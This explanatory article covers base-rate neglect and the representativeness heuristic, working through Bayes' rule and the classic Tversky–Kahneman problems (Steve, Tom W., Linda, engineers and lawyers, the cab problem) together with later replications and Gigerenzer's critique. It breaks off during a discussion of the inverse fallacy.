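# Representativeness and base-rate neglect: how people misjudge probabilities, and what this means for the numbers they give to inference systems

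## Base rates, evidence and Bayes' rule

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge how probable something is from the details of the case, while giving too little weight to how common such cases are. Psychologists often trace it to the representativeness heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging an outcome probable because it resembles a typical member of some class. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented both in the early 1970s, and researchers have argued ever since about the size of the effect, its causes and whether it counts as an error. This matters in practice because doctors, engineers and intelligence analysts supply probabilities to computer models, which can only calculate with the numbers they are given.

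The standard example comes from *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). A man called Steve is described by a former neighbour as "very shy and withdrawn", helpful, tidy and fond of order, and the problem is to judge how likely he is to be a farmer, salesman, airline pilot, librarian or physician. The paper reports that people given problems of this type rank the occupations by probability exactly as they rank them by similarity to the stereotype, and Steve sounds like a librarian. Ranking by similarity ignores the fact that there are many more farmers than librarians, because this doesn't affect how much Steve resembles either.

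The 1974 paper put no figure on "many more", but Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the United States has more than 20 male farmers for each male librarian (the economics site Econlib reproduces the passage). *Bayes' theorem*, a lesson from the popular mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, builds a worked example on that ratio, which it wrongly credits to the paper. The other numbers in the example are invented. Suppose that the neighbour's description fits 40% of librarians and 10% of farmers. Among 10 librarians and 200 farmers, it would then fit 4 librarians and 20 farmers. The chance that Steve is a librarian is therefore 4 in 24, or about 17%, even though the description is four times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer.

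The *base rate* is how common a class is in the relevant population. In this calculation there is one librarian to every 20 farmers, so the base rate of librarians is 1 in 21. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before a given piece of evidence is considered. For someone who knows nothing else about Steve, the base rate is the natural prior. The neighbour's sketch is *individuating information*, which is evidence about the particular case. Its *likelihood*, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true, here 40% if Steve is a librarian and 10% if he is a farmer. Dividing 40% by 10% gives the *likelihood ratio*, 4. The *posterior probability*, P(H|E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, here 17%.

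In everyday speech "likelihood" and "probability" mean the same thing, which makes it easy to confuse P(E|H) with P(H|E). The two can differ greatly. Forty per cent of librarians fit Steve's description, but only 17% of the people who fit it are librarians. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a similar medical example, in which 20% of patients have a disease and a test comes up positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has a 43% chance of being ill. Anyone who answers 90% has committed the *inverse fallacy*, mistaking one conditional probability for the other.

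### The odds form

Bayes' rule is the general statement of what the head count did. It is simplest in odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to its rival's:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, in symbols, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

For Steve this is 1/20 × 4 = 1/5. Odds of 1 to 5 mean one chance in six, the same 17%. The proof starts from the definition of P(H|E), which is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by P(E). The probability that both are true equals P(H) × P(E|H), so P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E). Dividing this equation for one hypothesis by the same equation for the other cancels P(E).

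Because P(E) cancels out, nobody has to know how common meek and tidy men are in general. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so 40% and 10% give the same answer as 4% and 1%. The psychologist Ward Edwards based a method on this in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), a report for the US Air Force. An expert who could not say how probable a piece of evidence is might still be able to say how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another.

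As evidence accumulates, each posterior becomes the prior for the next item. If a second neighbour independently describes Steve in the same way, another factor of 4 moves the odds from 1 to 5 up to 4 to 5, or 44%. Five such reports bring the probability to 98%. Someone who had ignored the farmers and started from even odds would by then be at 99.9%. That difference hardly matters, but after a single report the gap was 80% against 17%. The base rate therefore matters most when there is little evidence. Edwards thought that in a busy military warning system the incoming data would outweigh the starting odds within minutes, so the designers could choose those odds almost arbitrarily, as long as they avoided probabilities of 0 and 1.

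Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if the items of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If a second neighbour just repeats the first one's gossip, the second report adds nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1, not 4. Dependence can also make evidence stronger. In Edwards's example of a murder inquiry, the suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Together, these two facts move the odds much more than one would expect from looking at each alone.

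The prior odds also depend on the *reference class*, the population from which the base rate comes. For 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 810,000 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers and 195,000 librarians and media collections specialists, a ratio of about 4 to 1, not 20 to 1. With those prior odds and the same invented likelihoods, Steve's chance of being a librarian is close to even. But Steve is a man, and women made up 85% of the librarians and only 26% of the farmers, so the ratio among men is about 20 to 1.

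We can reach the same answer by starting with the odds for men and women together, 1/4, and treating Steve's sex as evidence. About 15% of librarians and 74% of farmers are men, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1/5, and 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. A fact can enter through the base rate or the likelihood ratio, but not both. Both calculations assume, but cannot show, that Steve is a random American man. Kahneman's later version of the problem asks the reader to assume that he came from a representative sample, but the 1974 version does not. 3Blue1Brown notes that some psychologists object to this ambiguity, because a reader who pictures an acquaintance might reasonably start from quite different odds.

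### Probability as a degree of belief

Steve either is or is not a librarian, so the 17% describes how strongly someone who knows certain things about him should believe that he is one. This is *subjective probability*. Edwards defined it as a number between zero and one for the extent to which "a somewhat idealized person" believes a statement to be true. He measured it in money: your probability for an event is the fraction of a dollar you would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if the event happens. The person is idealised in that their probabilities must be consistent, so those for "librarian" and "not a librarian" must add up to one. Someone who would pay 30 cents for the promise on "librarian" and 80 cents for the promise on "not a librarian" would spend $1.10 to receive exactly $1. The definition covers one-off events for which no frequency exists, and Edwards had such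 events in mind, for instance whether an object on an early-warning radar is a satellite launch or a missile. In *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), the statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further and argues that practically every numerical probability, including weather forecasts and health risks, is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions.

A probability understood as an opinion can be tested for internal consistency, but that test is weak. As Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, someone who thinks tails becomes more probable after every run of heads can still hold a perfectly consistent set of probabilities about coins. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, tests probabilities against the world. It can't be judged from a single outcome, since a general who gave himself a 70% chance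 and lost the battle may have judged badly or been unlucky. It takes many such forecasts to see whether generals who say 70% win about 70% of the time. On a graph of stated probability against actual frequency, perfect calibration is a 45-degree line. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) presents such a graph, based on 50,408 numerical estimates by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. These gaps are very large, although the estimates were quick survey answers, which measure intuition rather than worked analysis.

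Base-rate neglect would appear on the same kind of graph. A judge who reads Steve's description correctly, with a likelihood ratio of 4, but ignores that farmers outnumber librarians 20 to 1 will give every man who fits it an 80% chance of being a librarian, when only 17% of them are. Good calibration does not prove much skill, though. A judge who ignores the descriptions and says "1 in 21" for everyone in the population is perfectly calibrated, but that answer doesn't help tell librarians from farmers.

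### Where the numbers come from

An analyst with good records can estimate probabilities by counting. For example, a hospital that has tested thousands of patients knows how often its test comes up positive in the sick. Often no such records exist, and the analyst turns to *elicitation*, a procedure for drawing probabilities, or whole distributions over an uncertain quantity, from people for use in an analysis or model. In a Cold War example from Edwards, past experience with a radar might let an engineer calculate the chance that nothing is there when it reports thirty faint signals and one strong one. But no calculation gives the probability that Russia would have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour, so someone has to judge it. That person needs to understand both the subject and what a likelihood ratio is, which the analyst can't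 take for granted.

The judgements then go into an *inference system*, a program that computes conclusions from evidence and stored probabilities. Each stored probability is called a *parameter*. In an early system Edwards designed, experts estimated likelihood ratios for each report as it arrived, and a computer multiplied them into running odds. Five hypotheses and 100 reports therefore required 400 estimates. Later systems, including Bayesian networks, store such judgements in tables beforehand.

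Edwards's division of labour rested on his view that people understand what each item of evidence means but are bad at combining the items. His 1968 chapter, *Conservatism in human information processing*, summarises experiments in which people revised their opinions in the right direction but by too little, a pattern known as *conservatism*. It took between two and five observations to move them as far as one should have. He thought the main cause was this failure to combine evidence properly, which he called "misaggregation". If he was right, a computer can correct the error by doing the multiplication. That is a less complete remedy if people also misjudge the individual items. The experiments that Tversky and Kahneman ran a few years later made this harder to rule out, because a person who judges by resemblance may misjudge the evidence as well as forget the base rate. *Base rate neglect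 and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, a more recent paper, describes people as underweighting the prior, the likelihood or both.

Suppose that someone reads a description of Steve, thinks it four times as typical of librarians as of farmers, and puts the chance that he is a librarian rather than a farmer at 80%. She may know that farmers outnumber librarians 20 to 1 but have ignored this. That is an error in combining her numbers, and a machine given both will return 17%. Or she may believe that the two occupations are equally common. Then her base rate is wrong, but she has combined her numbers correctly, and the machine will also return 80%. She may also have made both mistakes. If she believes that there are two farmers per librarian and ignores even that, the machine will return 67%, which corrects only a small part of the error. Her answer is 80% in all three cases, so an experimenter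 who wants to find out which mistake people make has to control at least one of the numbers. The simplest way is to tell them the base rate.

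## Judging probability by resemblance

People who rank Steve's possible occupations by how well he fits each stereotype are using the representativeness heuristic. Kahneman and Tversky's *Subjective probability* (1972, reprinted in 1982) defines this as judging an event or a sample to be probable to the degree that it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" and "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated". For example, a birth order of three boys followed by three girls meets the first condition because it has the same even split as the population, but it fails the second because it looks too regular to have happened by chance.

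A person asked how probable it is that Steve is a librarian calls to mind a typical librarian, notes how closely Steve matches, and gives the closeness of the match as the probability. To judge a series of births or coin tosses, the person compares it with the population or process it came from, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called the "structure from which it originates". Treating similarity as probability is doubtful because the two are different quantities. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this "attribute substitution", in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, often without noticing. The theory has no formula for turning similarity into a percentage, so much of the early evidence consists of rankings and comparisons.

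Similarity is often a reasonable guide to probability. Other things being equal, a shy and tidy man is more likely to be a librarian than a loud and untidy one. Errors arise when something changes the probability but not the similarity. The base rate does this, as in Steve's case, and so does sample size. A sample with 60% boys is equally far from the expected half whether it contains 15 births or 1,500, but a gap that large is much less likely in the larger sample. The reliability of the evidence also affects the probability but not the similarity, since a personality sketch fits a stereotype just as well if its author was guessing.

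### Birth orders and hospitals

In the 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked 92 people to imagine a survey of all families with six children in a city. In 72 of these families the exact order of girls and boys was GBGBBG, and participants had to estimate how many had the order BGBBBB. If births are independent and boys and girls equally common, every exact order has a probability of 1 in 64, so the best estimate is also 72. But 75 of the 92 gave a lower number. The question was about exact orders, so it didn't matter that families with three boys and three girls are more common than families with five boys and one girl, by 20 to 6. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people gave lower estimates because BGBBBB looks less like the population. Participants also judged BBBGGG less likely than GBBGBG, though both have three of each, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to BBBGGG looking less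 random.

The question's wording may be responsible for much of this. A later experiment with 388 students at the University of California, San Diego, varied which order the question presented as the known quantity. With the original wording, 72% judged the less representative order to be the rarer one. When the question stated that 72 families had the less representative order and asked about the other, only 17% judged the less representative order to be rarer, and 57% judged it to be more common. Each order's resemblance to the population is the same in both versions, so resemblance can't explain the reversal. The researchers proposed that people assume whatever a speaker uses as the reference point is the more common thing. They found much the same pattern with red and blue marbles, where neither colour is more representative. They also found that students asked to write the opening sentence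 usually put the more common order in it, so the inference is sensible. Representativeness seemed to have only a small effect of its own.

The hospital problem concerns sample size. In the version in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, about 45 babies are born each day in a town's larger hospital and about 15 in its smaller one. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Of 95 undergraduates asked which hospital recorded more such days, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The correct answer is the smaller hospital. There, more than 60% means at least 10 boys out of 15, which has a probability of 15% and would happen on about 55 days a year. At the larger hospital, it means at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of 7% and would happen on about 25 days a year.

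Kahneman and Tversky had predicted this indifference. They wrote in *Subjective Probability* that sample size "does not represent any property of the population", so it should have little effect on someone who judges by resemblance. Other experimenters have found that people allow for sample size in many tasks, which suggests the students had some grasp of the principle but failed to apply it to this question.

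In a preregistered replication published in 2024, researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, then gave nine problems from the 1972 paper to 623 people online. They reproduced the original results for eight of the problems. But repeating a question in its original form shows only that people still answer it the same way. This is weak support for the explanation of those answers, as the experiment with the reversed birth orders shows.

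### Tom W.

A better test measures similarity separately and checks whether similarity predicts the probability judgements. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) ran such a test with three groups in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. The first group (69 people) estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were enrolled in each of nine fields. The second group (65 people) read a sketch of a student called Tom W., who was described as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, mechanical in his writing, given to corny puns and lacking in sympathy for other people. They then ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each.

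The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch and learned that a psychologist had written it from projective tests during Tom's final year of high school. In these tests, the psychologist interprets a person's responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The students then ranked the fields by the "likelihood", in the everyday sense of probability, that Tom was now studying each one.

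The table gives the averages for each field. A rank of 1 means most similar or most probable.

| Field | Estimated base rate | Similarity rank | Probability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
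| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The last two columns are almost the same. Judged probability correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated base rate. The second correlation is negative because Tom's sketch happens to fit small fields such as computer science, so anyone who ranks by fit alone will put the small fields first. It doesn't mean that people count a high base rate against a field.

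Probability judgments that correlate highly with similarity aren't necessarily wrong. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the first group's estimates put the odds at about 3 to 1 the other way. By Bayes' rule, the students could have been right if the sketch was more than three times as likely to describe a computer science student as a humanities or education student. But that would require accurate, informative evidence, which they didn't think they had. Their median estimate was that a first choice among the nine fields would be correct 23% of the time if it was based on projective tests, and 53% if it was based on what high-school students reported about their own interests and plans. Going by the first group's estimates, someone who always answered "humanities and education" without looking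 at the sketch would be right 20% of the time. The students let the sketch determine their ranking even though the accuracy they expected from such evidence was barely higher than that.

A second experiment varied the stated reliability of the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky gave people sketches of five boys, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview in ninth grade. They told one group that students make correct predictions from such descriptions about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group should have moved its rankings closer to the base rates, but it hardly did. The average correlation between a person's rankings and the base rates was .16 in this group and .13 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The low-accuracy group was less confident, however. On average, its members put the chance that their first choice was correct at 56%,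 compared with 70% in the high-accuracy group.

A weakness of the Tom W. study is that Kahneman and Tversky assumed the psychology students knew roughly which fields were large, rather than telling them the base rates. Another question in the second experiment supports that assumption. People ranked the fields for a student called Don, knowing only that he was now in graduate school, and their rankings had a correlation of .74 with the base rates. People evidently had a fair idea of the base rates but stopped using it once they had a description. A study of engineers and lawyers in the same paper removed the remaining doubt by stating the proportions.

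Researchers have checked the 1973 experiments less systematically than those of 1972. *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions* (Chan and Feldman, 2024) presents a plan to replicate all seven 1973 studies. Chan and Feldman told their reviewers that they knew of no earlier replication of the whole set.

### Predictions that are too extreme

The same problem arises when people predict a quantity, such as a student's grades, and here the average takes the place of the base rate. If an interview predicted grades perfectly, predictions based on it should vary as much as the grades do. If it was worthless, the best prediction for everyone would be the average grade. For anything in between, the prediction should lie somewhere between the average and the value that the interview suggests. When the relationship is linear, the rule is

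predicted distance from the average = r × observed distance from the average

where r is the correlation between the two quantities and both distances are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate whose interview was two standard deviations above average should get a prediction only 0.6 above. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Someone who predicts by resemblance won't make the adjustment, because the grade that best matches an outstanding interview is an outstanding grade.

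Kahneman and Tversky tested this by comparing two tasks. Some people read descriptions of college freshmen and judged how many of the class would make a better impression. Others read the same descriptions and predicted how each student's grades would rank in the class at the end of the year. Predicting grades involves much more uncertainty, so the predictions should have been closer to the middle, but they were about as spread out as the impressions. When the descriptions were five adjectives, the standard deviation was 24.0 percentile points for predictions and 25.7 for impressions. With longer reports, it was 21.4 for predictions and 22.2 for impressions.

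In another experiment, three groups predicted the grade averages of ten students from the same ten percentile scores. The first group was told that the scores were the students' class rankings by grade, so they only had to convert one scale into another. Ten extra percentile points raised their predicted grade average by 0.30. The second group was told that the scores came from a test of mental concentration on which the same person could score quite differently from day to day, but their figure was 0.29, which was not significantly different. Kahneman and Tversky told the third group that the scores came from a test of humour, and that humour could not predict grades with high accuracy. This group's figure was 0.22. Their predictions regressed towards the mean, but too little, because 0.22 would be right if humour and grades had a correlation of about 0.7.

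The students in these examples were invented and mistakes had no consequences, but professionals showed the same pattern. Officers on the Israeli army's selection board predicted the final training grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew from research that such predictions correlated only .2 to .4 with actual results, so their predictions should have been 20% to 40% as spread out as the grades. Instead, the two distributions were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

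Training in statistics gave little protection. Kahneman and Tversky asked 108 psychology graduate students for a range that would contain, with high confidence, the true IQ of a randomly chosen person who had scored 140 on an IQ test. Since a very high score probably includes some luck, the range should be centred below 140 (at 136, if the test has a reliability of 0.9). But 73 of the students centred it on 140, and 11 centred it higher. Another question, based on the experience of one of the two researchers, described flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually did worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre, and had concluded that praise was harmful. None of the graduate students pointed out that a trainee who has just done exceptionally well will tend to do less well next time whatever the instructor says.

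Judging by resemblance can also make people more confident when they have less reason to be. In one experiment, people predicted grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They knew that all four tests predicted grades equally well on their own, but that the tests in only one pair were highly correlated with each other. Correlated tests partly repeat each other, so together they carry less information than uncorrelated ones. Yet people were more confident in predictions from the correlated pair. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this was because consistent scores look more representative of a particular outcome. They called this kind of unwarranted confidence the *illusion of validity*.

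### Linda the bank teller

Any single prediction that is too extreme can be defended, since some outstanding interviewees do get outstanding grades. Errors in the Linda problem are harder to defend, because they break a rule that holds whatever the facts are, that two things can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. When these were the only two options, 85% chose the second, according to Jason Collins's blog post *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

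That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols,

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller)

and multiplying by a probability can never make a number larger. Similarity follows no such rule. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, and adding "feminist" to the description makes it more like her. Kahneman and Frederick later reported a correlation of .99 between how representative of Linda people found various outcomes and how probable they thought them.

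The main objection is that people may have understood the question differently. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the option "bank teller" might seem to mean a teller who is *not* a feminist. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also noted that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that "and" doesn't always mean what it does in logic. One way to prevent the first misreading is to show each person only one option. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups of Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, or how many were bank tellers and active feminists. The estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher. Among students who saw both options, 64% gave answers that obeyed the rule.

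Gigerenzer replied that the experiment revealed no inconsistency, because no individual in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was no better than saying that a drug trial proves nothing because no patient took both drugs. Both can be right. The experiment doesn't show that any one student held an illogical belief, but the two groups' estimates can't both be accurate, and they differed in the direction predicted from resemblance.

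Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated this kind of comparison with 1,032 people in a preregistered study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. On average, one group estimated that 9.9 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists". A further group answered about people who "are bank tellers and are feminists", a wording meant to keep them from reading "and" as "or", and their average was 19.6. So the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the effect, at least in this form of the problem.

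The same participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. The error did not appear in this case. People estimated that 18.4 out of 100 such men were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, so they judged the combination less likely, as logic requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggested that James was less typical of an artist than Linda was of a feminist, and they cited earlier research in which the error was most common when one half of the combination seemed improbable and the other probable. The participants' estimates are consistent with this explanation, since they thought that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists but only 36 in 100 people like James were artists. However, unlike the similarity rankings for Tom W., these frequency estimates do not measure resemblance independently.

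Another result suggests that resemblance to a described person isn't the only cause. Participants also estimated percentages for the whole US population, rather than for people like Linda. Their average estimates were 8.6% for bank tellers and 11.0% for feminist bank tellers.

### The charge of vagueness

The failure with James raises a general difficulty. If the theory can explain both the presence and the absence of an error by saying afterwards that one description was more representative than another, it is hard to see what would count against it. Gigerenzer had made this complaint for years. Gigerenzer (1991) credited Kahneman and Tversky's research programme with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic of psychology. But in a 1996 exchange with them, which *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* quotes at length, he called their heuristics "too vague to count as explanations".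 He argued that a label such as "representativeness" redescribes what people did without specifying the mental process or the conditions that trigger it. He wanted models precise enough to predict when people would use base rates.

Gigerenzer also argued that resemblance can't explain why the wording of the question matters. When people see both options, they make the error much less often if asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers than if asked how probable it is that she is one. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller equally well in both versions, so the change should make no difference if people judge by resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky, who had found this effect before Gigerenzer wrote about it, answered that people start from resemblance but correct themselves if something in the question makes it obvious that one group contains the other. Gigerenzer considered this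 more redescription, because they didn't explain what makes the relationship obvious in one wording and not in the other.

Kahneman and Tversky answered the general charge by saying that "much good psychology would fail this criterion". Their example was the work of the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see separate elements as wholes. The Gestalt rule that viewers group similar things together is useful, although it doesn't specify what they will see in every picture, and it outlasted early attempts to build exact models of the process. Kahneman and Tversky expected more progress from developing notions such as representativeness than from denying that they were real. Collins, who sides with them on several other points, considers the general charge the strongest part of Gigerenzer's case.

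How fair the charge is depends on the experiment. In the Tom W. study, a separate group judged similarity, and the theory then made a definite prediction about nine fields that could easily have failed. For the birth orders, Kahneman and Tversky assumed it was obvious which order was more representative, and the prediction failed when the reversed question produced the opposite answer. A defender could still say that people who read that 72 families had the order BGBBBB inferred that the city was unusual and most babies there were boys, which would make that order representative. A theory that allows such repairs is as vague as Gigerenzer said. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky offered only some expectations about when people use base rates, for instance that they would use them more when the base rates were extreme, and left a precise account to future research. Later researchers have proposed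 mathematical definitions of representativeness, which make it easier to test.

### Resemblance and base-rate neglect as separate errors

Maya Bar-Hillel raised a different problem in *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* (1984). The birth-order and hospital problems describe a population and ask about a sample from it, so how well the sample represents the population is at least the right sort of thing to consider. The Steve and Tom W. problems describe a person and ask which population he comes from, and the answer also depends on the base rate, however well people judge the resemblance. After reviewing the evidence, Bar-Hillel concluded that ignoring base rates, sample size and the predictability of the outcome is "conceptually distinct" from judging by representativeness.

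Judging by resemblance and neglecting base rates can each occur without the other. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy with a medical test ignores the base rate without comparing anyone to a stereotype. People who rate Linda as more probably a feminist bank teller than a bank teller have judged by resemblance, but no base rate would make their answer correct. Bar-Hillel regarded errors like the Linda one as direct results of the heuristic, since the probability judgements people make in such cases obey the logic of similarity. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1973 that their hypothesis "entailed" neglect of prior probabilities, but that follows only if people use resemblance alone. When guessing someone's occupation, a person could also start from resemblance and then adjust for how common each occupation is.

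Bar-Hillel also observed that people do take these factors into account when they judge how confident to be. The experiment with the five boys is consistent with this, since the warning about accuracy lowered people's confidence but didn't change their rankings.

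## Experiments that set a base rate against a description

In the engineer and lawyer study, unlike the Tom W. study in the same 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, all successful in their fields, and had written a short description of each. Another 86 people read the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, which they were told had been chosen at random from the 100. For each description, half the participants gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the man was an engineer, and half the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference to the results. Kahneman and Tversky also offered a bonus for estimates close to those of a panel of experts, whom they described as highly accurate.

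One of the five men was Jack, a 45-year-old married father of four. He was conservative, careful and ambitious, took no interest in political and social issues, and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Jack sounds like an engineer, but nobody knows exactly how many times better his description fits engineers than lawyers. The design gets round this. If R is the likelihood ratio for a description, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

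posterior odds with 70 engineers = 70/30 × R

posterior odds with 30 engineers = 30/70 × R

Dividing the first line by the second cancels R and leaves

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

For any description, the odds that its subject is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in one group as in the other. This requires only that the two groups read the descriptions in the same way on average.

The size of the gap in percentage points depends on the description. If Jack's is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, the group told of 30 engineers should answer 63% and the group told of 70 should answer 90%. If it is 20 times as likely, the answers should be 90% and 98%. A small gap in percentage points can therefore be correct when the evidence is nearly conclusive, so the odds make a better test.

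The answers averaged 50% in the group told of 30 engineers and 55% in the group told of 70. The odds therefore differed by a factor of 1.22, whereas Bayes' rule requires a factor of 5.44. If 50% was right for the first group, the second should have said 84%. This comparison is rough because it averages over five different descriptions, but for each description, the two groups' median answers were also closer to being equal than to differing as Bayes' rule predicts.

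The base rate had a small effect, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred such experiments. *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), a textbook chapter, is therefore wrong to describe the 1973 result as nonsignificant. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people "largely ignored" the prior probabilities, and some later psychologists dropped the "largely". Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, quotes two who wrote that many people "generally ignore base rates completely". The averages can't show whether everyone adjusted a little for the base rate or about one person in seven applied it in full.

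### Dick, and the man with no description

After the five descriptions, people answered a question about a man chosen at random from the 100, with no description. Their median answers were 30% and 70%, exactly the base rates. They had evidently noticed these rates and knew how to use them.

They answered differently about Dick, one of the five, who was 30, married without children, able, highly motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to fit engineers and lawyers equally well, so its likelihood ratio should be 1 and the answers should again be 30% and 70%. Both groups gave a median of 50%. Judging by resemblance would produce this answer, because Dick resembles a typical engineer as much as a typical lawyer. Some people may also have written "50" to mean they had no idea, but the same people didn't do this when they had no description.

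Later experiments show that the result for Dick depends on when people read his description. Gigerenzer compared the available studies by the gap between the two groups' answers, which should be 40 points if people rely on the base rate alone. The gap was 0 in the original study, which used five descriptions, 1 point in a study with six, and 18 points in a study with two. Three studies found gaps of 24, 31 and 37 points among people who read about Dick first. Gigerenzer proposed that a description like Jack's leads people to guess occupations from hobbies and political interests, and that they keep doing so when they reach Dick. On this account, people who start with Dick find no such clues and rely on the base rate.

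Most of these studies came from different researchers, so other differences between them could matter. But Gigerenzer and two colleagues obtained both the 1-point gap and the 37-point gap, which makes order the most likely explanation. So worthless information doesn't automatically make people ignore the base rate. The finding for informative descriptions like Jack's is better supported. When the same team repeated the study in 1988 and, as in the original, only told participants that the selection was random, participants again neglected the base rate, although less than in 1973.

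Chan and Feldman plan a close repeat of the engineer and lawyer study as part of their replication of the 1973 paper, but they do not appear to have published any results. The results section in their manuscript on the review site uses randomly generated answers to show reviewers what the finished paper would look like, so its figures are not evidence of how people judge probabilities. According to *Reply to 3rd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, they aim to recruit 800 people online, more than three times the size of the original samples. When a reviewer asked them to be clear about what a success or a failure would mean, they replied in *Reply to 2nd RNR decision letter reviews #609* that they would be careful about drawing definite conclusions from a single replication. FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1970s* has no entry for the 1973 paper, but it also leaves out the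 1972 paper, which researchers have replicated, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the 1973 paper has not been replicated.

### The cab problem

The engineer and lawyer study can show that the two groups' answers differ too little, but not what either group should have answered, because Jack's description has no agreed likelihood ratio. The cab problem, also devised by Kahneman and Tversky, includes every number needed to calculate an answer. Bar-Hillel (1977) words it this way in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*. In a city, 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly about 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was green?

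The prior odds on Green are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, because the witness calls 80% of Green cabs green and 20% of Blue ones. The posterior odds are therefore

15/85 × 4 = 12/17

which is a probability of 12/29, or 41%. A head count gives the same answer. If the witness saw 100 typical cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones green, and would wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones green. Only 12 of these 29 cabs really are Green.

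In one of Bar-Hillel's samples, 36% of the 52 people answered exactly 80%, which was also the median. Only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. Most of her participants were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered the problems in their entrance exam, so they had good reason to try hard. Across three studies with a total of 147 people, 80% was both the median and the most common answer.

Researchers also gave variations of the problem to about 350 people. They changed the order of the information, the base rate, the witness's accuracy and the colour he named, and they replaced the percentages with words such as "most" and "rarely". In every version, the median and the most common answer matched the witness's accuracy.

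### The inverse fallacy as a rival explanation

A person who ignores the base rate starts from even odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 4 and arrives at 80%. But people could reach the same answer without weighing any evidence, by repeating the 80% stated in the problem. They would reason that the witness is right 80% of the time and said "Green", so there is an 80% chance that the cab was Green. This is the inverse fallacy, which treats P(E|H) as P(H|E).

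Bar-Hillel calls this argument "very seductive", and its premise is true. The witness correctly identifies 80% of the cabs he sees. But he is right 96% of the time when he says "Blue" and only 41% of the time when he says "Green", because Blue cabs far outnumber Green ones. He says "Blue" far more often, so the weighted average of the two figures is 80%.

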